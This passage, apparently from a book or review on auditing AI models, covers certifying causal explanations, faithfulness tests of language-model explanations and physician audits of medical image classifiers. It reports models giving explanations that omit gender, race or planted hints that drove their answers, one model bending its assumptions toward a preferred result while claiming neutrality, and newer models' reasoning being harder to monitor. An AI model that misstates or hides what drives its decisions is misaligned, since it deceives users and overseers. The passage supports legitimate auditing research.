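In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure. Their main example uses images of three handwritten digits, called the pointer, the left digit and the right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large and the rest as small. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large pointer selects the right digit. The correct label is 1 when the selected digit is large.

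In every observed image, the large digits are close to red and the small ones close to green. A network could therefore label every observed image correctly using either shape or colour. Suppose the pointer is a red 7, the left digit a green 2 and the right digit a red 9. Both rules give 1, because the pointer selects the 9. If we recolour the 7 green, the rule based on shape still gives 1, but the rule based on colour now selects the green 2 and gives 0.

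No amount of observational data can separate the two rules, just as it cannot separate equivalent causal graphs. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. A learning method given only the usual images receives the same data whichever rule is right, so it returns the same model. The two rules disagree on 26.6% of the single-digit edits in the experiment, and on each of those edits the model must be wrong under at least one rule. Its error is therefore at least half of 26.6%, or 13.3%, under one of the two rules.

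Ordinary image networks did worse than this minimum. After training on 60,000 images, they made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of single-digit edits because they had learned the colours. The figure was also 26% with 300 training images, so the extra data made no difference. It fell to 3% with 60,000 images when one digit in ten had a random colour, because the training data then included digits whose colour did not match their size.

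Someone who can intervene on the network does not have to wait for such images. The procedure, called Interventional Separation Selection, works as follows.

1. List all the candidate accounts that fit what the network has done so far.
2. Find the cheapest intervention for which two of the remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
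4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit can separate the remaining candidates.

The last step provides the certificate. If the true account was on the original list, it never predicts wrongly, so it is never eliminated. Several candidates may remain, but they all make the same predictions for every intervention within the limit, so their predictions also match the true account's. Anyone can check this from the list and the recorded results, without knowing which candidate is true.

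### What a certificate costs

In a simplified version of the experiment, each digit is either pure red or pure green. The network's internal classification of a digit could depend on its shape, on its colour, on both together or on either one. With three digits, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate explanations. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best halve the list, so it takes at least six experiments to get from 64 to 1. The procedure never needed more than six experiments to certify every intervention that changed up to two variables.

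In the main version, the colours vary continuously from green (0) to red (1), so there are infinitely many candidates. The software uses solvers like those that prove which inputs produced a decision to check whether any two remaining candidates could differ by more than 0.05 in the predicted probability. The penalty for recolouring a digit equals the change in its hue, and the penalty for replacing it with a digit of the other size is 1. The table gives averages per image over 15 networks, with ten images per network.

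| Cost limit | Possible edits | Edits the procedure ran | Their total cost | Total cost with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 212 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 757 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 333.1 |

Khanzadeh and colleagues then checked the certificates by running every possible edit. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true account had been on the list.

The figure of 13.6 applies more narrowly than it seems to, because each certificate covers edits of only one image and the next image needs a new one. A limit of 0.5 also rules out replacing a digit, so the certificate covers only recolouring. An auditor could instead run all 212 edits, without needing a list of candidates or having to assume that the true one is on it. The procedure is worthwhile when there are too many interventions to run them all, or when each one takes a lot of time or other resources.

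Finding the next intervention can then become the slowest step. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention within the cost limit separates two candidates is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The search stays manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables, because the software can check every possible intervention in order of cost.

### When the true account is not on the list

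The guarantee fails if the true account is missing from the list, and the procedure gives no warning when this happens. The listed accounts may agree with one another and all be wrong.

In every candidate account, one internal unit holds the network's judgement about the pointer and determines which digit the network selects. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which a unit held this judgement but a separate part of the network, the bypass, selected the digit. Overwriting the unit therefore had no effect, although every candidate account predicted that it would.

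To save experiments, the procedure skips those on which the candidates agree. Here the candidates all made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so under this rule there was no reason to test it. With a cost limit of 1 and interventions on the unit allowed, 97% of the runs ended in a void certificate.

The remedy is to check some of the skipped interventions at random. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the void certificates. The number of checks needed depends on how often the shared predictions fail. If they fail for 5% of interventions, twenty checks have a 64% chance of finding a failure, and about sixty are needed for a 95% chance. Even sixty checks will usually miss errors that affect only one intervention in a thousand.

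When the auditor could edit only the images, all the certificates for the bypass networks were correct. The candidates described the unit wrongly but still predicted how the networks would respond to edited images. A certificate based on edits to the input can therefore support claims about the network's behaviour, but not about how it works inside.

For the other networks, the true account was also sometimes missing from the list of candidates. This happened for 4% of the images, because the software had estimated the candidates' limits from other digits. About 12% of the certificates for those images were void.

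The experiments also avoided the problem of alignment, because Khanzadeh and colleagues built their networks so that a single known unit encoded the judgement about each digit. In an ordinary network, someone would first have to train an alignment map, which brings back the risk of fitting the map to the account. A developer who wants a certificate could instead train the network to pass the swap tests from the start, a method the Stanford AI Lab calls interchange intervention training. An outside auditor who has to take the network as it is can't use this method.

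### What the expert supplies

The procedure starts from a list of candidate causes, and for most real systems someone who knows the field has to help write it. For a network that reads chest X-rays, the obvious candidate is fluid in the lung. A radiologist might add that the prediction could depend on whether the patient was lying down, or on marks that a particular hospital's equipment leaves on its images. A credit analyst might suspect that a lending model uses the applicant's postcode as a substitute for income.

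A short list of candidate explanations makes certification easier, which gives a company an incentive to leave candidates out. If the list has only one candidate, there is no rival to test it against, and the stopping rule is satisfied before anyone has run an experiment. An auditor who had never thought of colour could have certified a colour-based network as shape-based in this way. A certificate should therefore include the original list and name who proposed it, and an expert who had no part in building the model should be able to add to the list.

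Experts also need to choose which interventions to consider and how much each one counts toward the limit. In the digit experiment, a change of hue counts for less than a change of digit because Khanzadeh and colleagues chose to weight them that way. A bank like the crooked one Baron imagines could make a change in an applicant's race exceed the limit, and its certificate would then not cover race. A physician would want the limit to allow changes that patients really undergo, such as a new prescription, even if they alter many entries in the record at once.

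An expert can sometimes check a fact instead of running an experiment. Suppose a bank's system refuses anyone who fails any of five checks or whom a manager has blocked by hand. An applicant failed all five checks, and an auditor wants to know whether a manager had also blocked her. To find out by experiment, the auditor would have to correct all five entries at once and see whether the system still refused her. A loan officer could instead look in the manager's log. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, one verified fact can replace an intervention, however many entries the intervention would have to change.

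## Checking the reasons a language model gives for its decisions

A language model can explain a decision in the words a physician or credit analyst would use, so nobody has to translate pixels or hidden units into concepts first. This makes the explanation easy to read and persuasive to reviewers, but it may still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what drove the decision.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and each had a couple of good qualities. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 answers. Its explanations cited skills and traits 85% of the time, age 62%, and gender never. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred candidate A, now a 54-year-old woman, 70% of the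 time. One explanation before the swap cited the younger candidate's energy as a reason to choose her, and one after the swap cited the older candidate's experience.

If a language model explains a decision by citing a person's skills but not their gender, the explanation implies that changing the skills could have changed the decision and changing the gender could not. Anyone who can edit the question and ask the model again can test both claims.

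### Edited restaurant reviews

The approach comes from *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built. They paid online workers to rewrite 2,299 real reviews so that one concept changed (food, service, ambiance or noise) and the rest stayed the same. In a toy example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster" while the decor stays excellent and the waiter stays rude. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the concept had changed as intended.

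The effect of a concept on a model is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. When edits changed the food from bad to good, human readers' star ratings rose by 1.84 on average, and the ratings predicted by BERT, an early language model, rose by 1.90 for the same edits. For service, readers' ratings rose by 0.98 and BERT's by 1.42, so BERT gave service more weight than readers did.

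Abraham and colleagues used the measured effects to evaluate existing explanation methods, including a version of Shapley values for concepts. Almost all of them performed worse than a simple baseline, which looks for another real review with the desired combination of concepts and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews.

### From an explanation to a score

Matton and colleagues apply the same idea to the reasons a model gives for its answers. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists each question's concepts, their current values and some plausible alternatives. It then writes edited questions that either replace a concept's value or remove the concept so that a reader can't tell what its value was. The model under test answers the original question and each edited one 50 times.

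The effect of an edit is

sum over all answers of p′ × ln( p′ / p )

where p is the share of responses that gave this answer to the original question and p′ is the share after the edit. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. If a concept has several edits, its effect is the average.

GPT-4o also reads the explanations and decides which concepts each one presents as an influence. An explanation that mentions gender only to dismiss it does not count as citing gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they favour those with smaller effects.

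In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department in the morning with mild nausea and a tightness in the chest that comes and goes. The hospital asks a language model whether a doctor should see her at once or she can wait. The model answers "at once" 40% of the time and "can wait" 60% of the time.

| Concept | Edit | "At once" after the edit | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
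|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | Comes and goes → constant | 55% | 0.05 | 95% |
| Nausea | Mild → severe | 50% | 0.02 | 80% |
| Sex | Woman → man | 80% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Time of arrival | Morning → evening | 40% | 0 | 0% |

For sex, the calculation is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.5.

The explanations meet Baron's basic standard because the symptoms they cite affect the answer, but they don't meet the complete standard because they leave out the concept with the largest effect. Heart attacks are more common among men of that age, so a physician might accept some difference between the sexes. But a physician who reads only about tightness and nausea has no reason to ask whether a difference of 40 percentage points is too large.

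With only 50 answers per question, chance can easily move a rate of 40% by 14 points either way, so the apparent effect of nausea may not be real. Matton and colleagues reduce this noise by analysing all the questions together. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic ones, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though not always in the same direction. The analysis then moves each noisy estimate towards the typical effect for its kind of concept. However, if a model took account of sex only in cases of chest pain, this assumption could make the effect look smaller than it is.

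### Social bias and medical questions

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers and 30 from medical licensing exams. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

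The oldest model scored best on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The individual cases are more informative.

In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o nearly always replied that it could not answer. When race and gender were removed from the question, it picked the person asking about prices 95% of the time, up from 8%. Its explanations were unfaithful because they never gave race or gender as a reason. Matton and colleagues attribute such refusals to safety training, and most people would probably prefer a refusal to a guess here. But the training had not removed the bias, since the model picked the person asking about prices more than three times as often when that person was a Black man.

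A medical question described a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked how to manage her condition long term. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose cognitive behavioural therapy, but when the remark that she was alert and oriented was removed, it usually chose in-patient psychiatric care. This remark had an effect of 0.32, the largest of any concept, yet none of the model's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of 0.07. The researchers point out that the remark may be a medically sound reason for the choice, but a physician relying on the explanations would have double-checked her blood pressure and pulse instead of whether she was alert and oriented.

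Models can also score well on this test. The text clearly answered five of the social questions, such as who stayed in the car when one person had remained in the driver's seat. All three models scored 0.95 on these.

However, a correlation does not measure the size of the effects. In a question about two office workers, no edit had an effect of more than 0.03 on GPT-4o, yet the model's score was 0.80. That score comes from tiny differences and from the pooling across questions. A certificate should therefore report the effects and citation rates themselves.

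### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

It would be simpler to have the model name a change that would reverse its decision, but models are poor at finding the smallest such change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models can usually rewrite a case so that their answer changes, but they change far more than necessary. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant that she would be approved if she tripled her income, which is true but useless to her if a much smaller increase would be enough. When models were asked for the smallest sufficient change, most of their rewrites failed to change the answer.

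Larger models seem to be better at rewriting an input so that their own prediction reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in how often the rewrites did this. The rewrites also stayed close in meaning to the original, but that is a weaker requirement than being the smallest change that reverses the prediction. Checking for a reversal takes only another run of the model.

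### How often models disclose an influence

Most published disclosure rates come from a different experiment, in which researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports disclosure rates in that study as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

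Young gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. These models write out their reasoning before the answer, and users often see only the answer. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to, words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer 32% of the time, only in the reasoning 55% of the time, and in neither 12% of the time. The share of cases with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

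These figures are rough. The keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. Some models may also have chosen the wrong option for reasons unrelated to the hint.

Disclosure rates depend as much on the judge as on the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, reports rates of 70%, 74% and 83% for the same 10,276 cases judged in three ways. *Lie to Me* (2026), another companion paper, reports 97% under one judge and 54% under a stricter one for hints that appeal to a professor's opinion. Readers of a certificate therefore need the judge's instructions to interpret its disclosure rate.

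*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers, and then asked the models to explain their answers. Most models rarely mentioned the inserted sentences. Qwen3-235B mentioned them 71% of the time when they were plausible, but only 18% when they were extreme.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, without relying on artificial hints or insertions. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In two applications with identical finances,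 it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The researchers report an influence as undisclosed if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the edit reversed the decision. For religion, the rate was 12%. This measure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Suppose that adding a religion to 100 applications turns 8 refusals into approvals and 4 approvals into refusals, a net effect of 4 percentage points. If the religion never counts against anyone, the 4 new refusals are due to chance or wording, and so, most likely, are about 4 of the new approvals. Religion then caused only about 4 of the 12 reversals, and the explanations for the rest correctly omitted it.

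Arcuschin and colleagues also make models look better by counting a concept as disclosed even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, by far the most open of the seven models about its reasons, often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, that statement is false, and the method of Matton and colleagues would count the background as omitted from the explanation.

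The problem persists in more capable models. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 makes an estimate that can fall on the "good" or the "bad" side of a threshold. The model often reached a figure on the bad side, then revised its assumptions until the figure was on the good side. Its full reasoning almost always included a statement that it meant to be unbiased.

Little public data exists for the newest models. Davies and Bearman (2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*) checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish against five indicators, including a set of faithfulness tests, and found that no company reports all five. OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing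 any reasoning. Google DeepMind also said its Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor. Testers can still check such models with edited questions, because this requires only the models' answers and stated reasons.

### Edits that change too much or too little

The test assumes that each edit changes only one concept. Matton and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's edits by hand and found errors in 6% of the social ones and 10% of the medical ones. One error was in the drug question, where GPT-4o was supposed to change only the race of the two people but also changed their genders. The edit therefore confounded race with gender, and the result can't show which of the two mattered.

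Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen the edits, and it discarded 42% of the candidate concepts because their edits also changed something else. This screening makes the remaining results more reliable, but it leaves the discarded concepts untested, and some of them may have influenced decisions.

An edit can also change too little. Deleting the word "anorexic" from the question about the cheerleader had almost no effect on any model, although every explanation cited her anorexia. The models could still infer the diagnosis because the rest of the text describes her refusing meals and thinking she is fat. The small effect counts against the explanations, though they were probably right. Changing one concept at a time fails here, as it did for the applicant with both a clean record and a guarantor. Matton and colleagues propose editing related concepts together.

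When one concept in a text is changed, it is sometimes unclear which other concepts should stay fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts with a structural causal model of the concepts and uses a language model to turn their values into a text such as a CV. Changing one concept also changes those that depend on it, much as a change in an applicant's income changes her savings. Matton and colleagues hold all the other concepts fixed, which suits an explanation meant to list direct influences.

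### Edits written by another model

In the experiments of Matton and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the edits, judged the explanations and was also one of the models tested. Any tendency it has, such as overlooking indirect references to race, could affect all three. Human editors avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and Toker and colleagues regard human edits as an imperfect substitute for a real intervention. Toker and colleagues' own texts follow exactly from a known causal model, but they are synthetic.

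Language models also tend to fix grammar and smooth the tone of whatever they rewrite. A loan model that favours formal writing might then respond to these edits instead of the intended change. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting the text twice. To test the effect of religion, the language model adds a mention of religion to an application, then removes it in a second rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the effect of the unintended edits, because the language model has edited both.

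*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tests models on clinical questions, deletes the relevant text instead of using an editor to change it. This method is easy to repeat and makes clear what changed. But deletion can't change a patient's sex from female to male, and the model may still be able to infer a deleted diagnosis from the remaining text.

### Concepts nobody listed

If a concept isn't listed, nobody edits it, and omitting it from the explanations doesn't lower their score. Removing the row for sex from the triage example would change the correlation from −0.5 to about 0.9.

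Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model read 30 sample cases and propose a list of concepts. It proposed English proficiency and formal tone, which audits limited to race and gender would have missed. In a separate check, they secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain concepts, and the procedure detected 34 of the 40 biases. However, the check used concepts already on the list, so it does not measure how many concepts the list leaves out.

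People can also supply concepts to the procedure. A triage nurse might know that the night shift writes shorter notes, or that some colleagues record a patient's complaint in the patient's own words while others translate it into medical terms. Neither is a fact about the patient, so a model asked to list the patient's characteristics could easily miss both.

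## Expert audits and how often they catch errors

In medical imaging, experts can discover influences on a model that nobody listed in advance. Software generates two versions of the same image that a classifier scores differently, and a physician names what differs between them. These counterfactual images show how the picture would have to differ for the output to change. The physician may name a difference that had no effect on the output, or overlook the one that did.

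### Five melanoma classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used such images to audit five classifiers that tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the classifier that won a 2020 competition.

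1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to redraw images. Training rewarded it if the new image looked real, if the classifier gave the new image the requested output, and if redrawing it a second time roughly restored the original.
2. The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original. The researchers kept a pair only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold and neither had visible flaws.
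3. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined every pair separately. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was the malignant one. They said which image looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences.
4. The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted each difference, and in which direction.

The dermatologists wrote about the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then turned those phrases into a menu but left room for new entries. The originals were 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

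An earlier version of this technique was vulnerable to confounding because it trained the generator to make its malignant versions resemble the real images that the classifier labeled malignant. If those images happened to contain more rulers, the generator would have learned to add rulers, even if they had no effect on the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with all the real images, which discourages irrelevant changes but doesn't prove that there are none.

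### What the dermatologists noticed

The most frequent difference, for every classifier, was how dark the lesion was. The dermatologists noted it in most of the pairs.

| Difference | Effect on the output | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists read it the same way |
| Irregular pigment network, more colours, blue-white veil | Usually more malignant, though not every classifier uses all three | Recognised signs of melanoma |
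| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but no diagnostic guideline includes them |
| Redness | Depends on the classifier | Occurs with melanoma and with harmless lookalikes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | Probably irrelevant, though it hints at where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | An effect of lighting or camera settings |
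| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Skin tone or lighting, and worrying in either case |

The pairs can also explain individual mistakes. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign. In the paired version that it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler and redder, with less hair around it. Dermatologists would not consider a lesion more suspicious because it was paler.

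The dermatologists couldn't tell which classifier each pair came from, so their expectations about what a melanoma classifier uses can't explain why results differed among the five classifiers, or why ModelDerm's were reversed. Those expectations could still explain some of what the five have in common. The audit will also miss any pattern a classifier relies on that dermatologists cannot see or have no word for.

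DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without the generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images produced more benign outputs from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because the test changes the input directly and anyone with the software can repeat it. Most of the other findings depend on the assumption that the generator changed nothing irrelevant, because there is no reliable way to alter only a feature such as the pigment network.

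The finding about darker skin came up most often for SIIM-ISIC, a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. But the generator may blend skin tone with lighting, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their images can't separate the two. Experts could certify that darkening the skin around a lesion in this way makes the classifier's output more malignant. To certify that it treats patients with dark skin differently, they would first have to test it on photographs of such patients.

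### A panel for eight prediction tasks

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google gave the last step to a more varied group. Their classifiers predicted cataracts, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye; smoking, high blood pressure and sex from photographs of the retina; and abnormalities and race from chest X-rays.

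Their generator, StylEx, has thousands of internal settings, each ideally controlling one visible aspect of the image. The software turned 3,904 of these settings up and down on 1,000 images per classifier. It kept a setting if changing it moved the prediction in a consistent direction, and by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about a tenth. It kept 42 settings across the eight tasks. The panel then discussed 15 of them, looking at five animated examples of each.

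The panel had seven members for chest X-rays, including a radiologist, and eight for eye images, including two ophthalmologists. The other members included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in how people use computers. The clinicians first described what was changing in the images, then the social scientists read their notes and added comments. Everyone then searched the literature and met to discuss the likely reasons for the changes.

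Seven of the 15 attributes were known medical signs, such as an enlarged heart on an abnormal X-ray. Two remained unresolved: paler eyelid margins with high blood sugar, and denser-looking bones in X-rays that the classifier labelled as coming from Black patients. The panel attributed the other six, at least tentatively, to confounding or to how the data were produced.

| Prediction | What raised it | The panel's explanation |
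|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Women are more likely both to wear eyeliner and to have low haemoglobin |
| High blood sugar | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | The clinics had referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were healthier |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A darker image | Sicker patients have X-rays in bed, with portable machines whose exposure varies |
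| Black patient | Lower collarbones | The share of X-rays taken in bed differed by race in this dataset |
| Black patient | Smaller upper lungs | Lung disease, and the chance of a diagnosis, depend on social conditions |
| Male patient | More visible vessels behind the retina | Short-sightedness or eye pigment may have differed between the men and women in this dataset |

The eyeliner finding is the most convincing of these. The classifier also predicted the patient's sex, and thickening the eyeliner raised the predicted chance that the patient was a woman. An ophthalmologist would probably have recognised this confounder without a panel. Explaining the pale ring took more people. The clinicians, who at first didn't know the direction of the effect, reasoned that the ring comes with age and that diabetes tends to worsen over time, so a thicker ring should go with higher blood sugar. The classifier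 instead associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. Colleagues who knew the dataset then suggested that referrals had removed the sickest older patients, and they checked this by plotting blood sugar and eye disease against age.

This episode also shows how easily experts can explain a result in either direction. The panel first reasoned that collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken in bed and that Black patients are in hospital more often, which predicts the reverse of what the classifier did. A second idea, about curvature of the spine, also predicted the reverse. The panel then pointed out that in this dataset 69% of the X-rays of Black patients came from bedside machines, compared with 76% for White patients. This difference could explain the classifier's behavior, but nobody tested it.

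According to the results section and the panel's notes, darker, overexposed images raised the prediction of an abnormality, but according to the abstract, underexposed ones did. The panel's explanation would fit either result, because portable machines produce both kinds of image, so the fit gives the explanation little support.

Lang and colleagues call the panel's conclusions hypotheses and say that their method does not establish causes. The more serious problem is how they chose the 15 attributes. For lack of time, one expert in each field picked them from the 42, partly according to whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This is sensible when looking for new medical signs but counterproductive in an audit for errors, because it can exclude the shortcuts that no physician would expect, which the auditor wants to find.

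### Realistic pictures of the retina

Physicians can judge a generated image only if it looks like something they know. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, measured how well a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, produces such images. The model turns noise into an image step by step, and a classifier steers each step towards "healthy" or towards diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes.

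Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at three photographs at a time, two real and one generated, and tried to pick out the generated one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. When an older method generated the images, the ophthalmologists were right about 90% of the time.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists decided whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The difference is well within what chance could produce, but with so few images the test could have missed a much larger one, since the confidence interval includes a fall to about 64%. Ilanchezian and colleagues had also picked generated images that most people in the first test had taken for real.

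Neither test measured what the classifier responds to. An ophthalmologist can confirm that a generated haemorrhage looks like a haemorrhage, whether or not haemorrhages affect the classifier's output. This matters because the diffusion model often removed lesions even when the classifier gave it little guidance. The classifier's guidance was too weak to add visible lesions, so the researchers blended in guidance from a second classifier, which was trained to resist tiny changes to the image but was less accurate (74% against 81%, averaged over healthy and diseased eyes). Some of the lesions in the pictures may therefore reflect the second classifier rather than the one being explained.

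Results were weaker for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists beat chance for every type of scan and spotted two thirds of the generated healthy ones. The software had filled in the cavities that disease leaves but had not restored the retina's normal thickness. The classifier may not use thickness, or the generator may be unable to redraw it, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the pictures alone.

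### Faults planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of what the skin classifiers respond to, so we don't know how many influences the dermatologists missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this problem by training models with faults they had chosen. One model estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to every training image from the pre-puberty stage so that the model would learn to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

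They then tested whether the model had learned the fault. They added the tag to images that the model had assigned to other stages, and counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the stage before puberty. They counted a model as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three faults.

Next they tested four methods of making heat maps, which show the pixels that supposedly mattered. For a faulty model and an image with the tag, the correct heat map marks only the tag. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For the blurred background they scored between 0.13 and 0.21, so the heat maps hardly revealed it. The methods also gave false alarms when a sound model received an image with the tag. Their heat maps still resembled the one for a faulty model, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61.

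An auditor who has never heard of the tag may look only at images without it. For such images, the heat maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not reveal the fault. By their own rule of thumb, though, a score below 0.4 means that two images look only weakly alike, so with those three methods the heat maps of faulty models did look different. But an auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know what the heat maps of a sound one would look like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown faults, though a difference that software can measure helps reviewers only if they notice it.

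Adebayo and colleagues studied what people notice by asking 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
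|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group to reject the faulty model had received the warning and seen scores for named concepts. Somebody has to choose those concepts, so the method works best when the auditor already suspects the fault. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 for the faulty model but not for the sound one. This is a slight sign of detection, which the paper's summary somewhat underplays. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and neutral ratings from reviewers would be unlikely to make a hospital cancel a purchase.

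### Clinicians with a biased model

The participants in that study were judging dog breeds and had nothing at stake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested hospital clinicians on diagnosis, which is part of their normal work. More than 450 clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as the cause. They judged two cases without help, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

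The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. Predictions from the ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, a clinician who saw the bones highlighted had to infer that the model was using them, recognize that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and therefore distrust the prediction.

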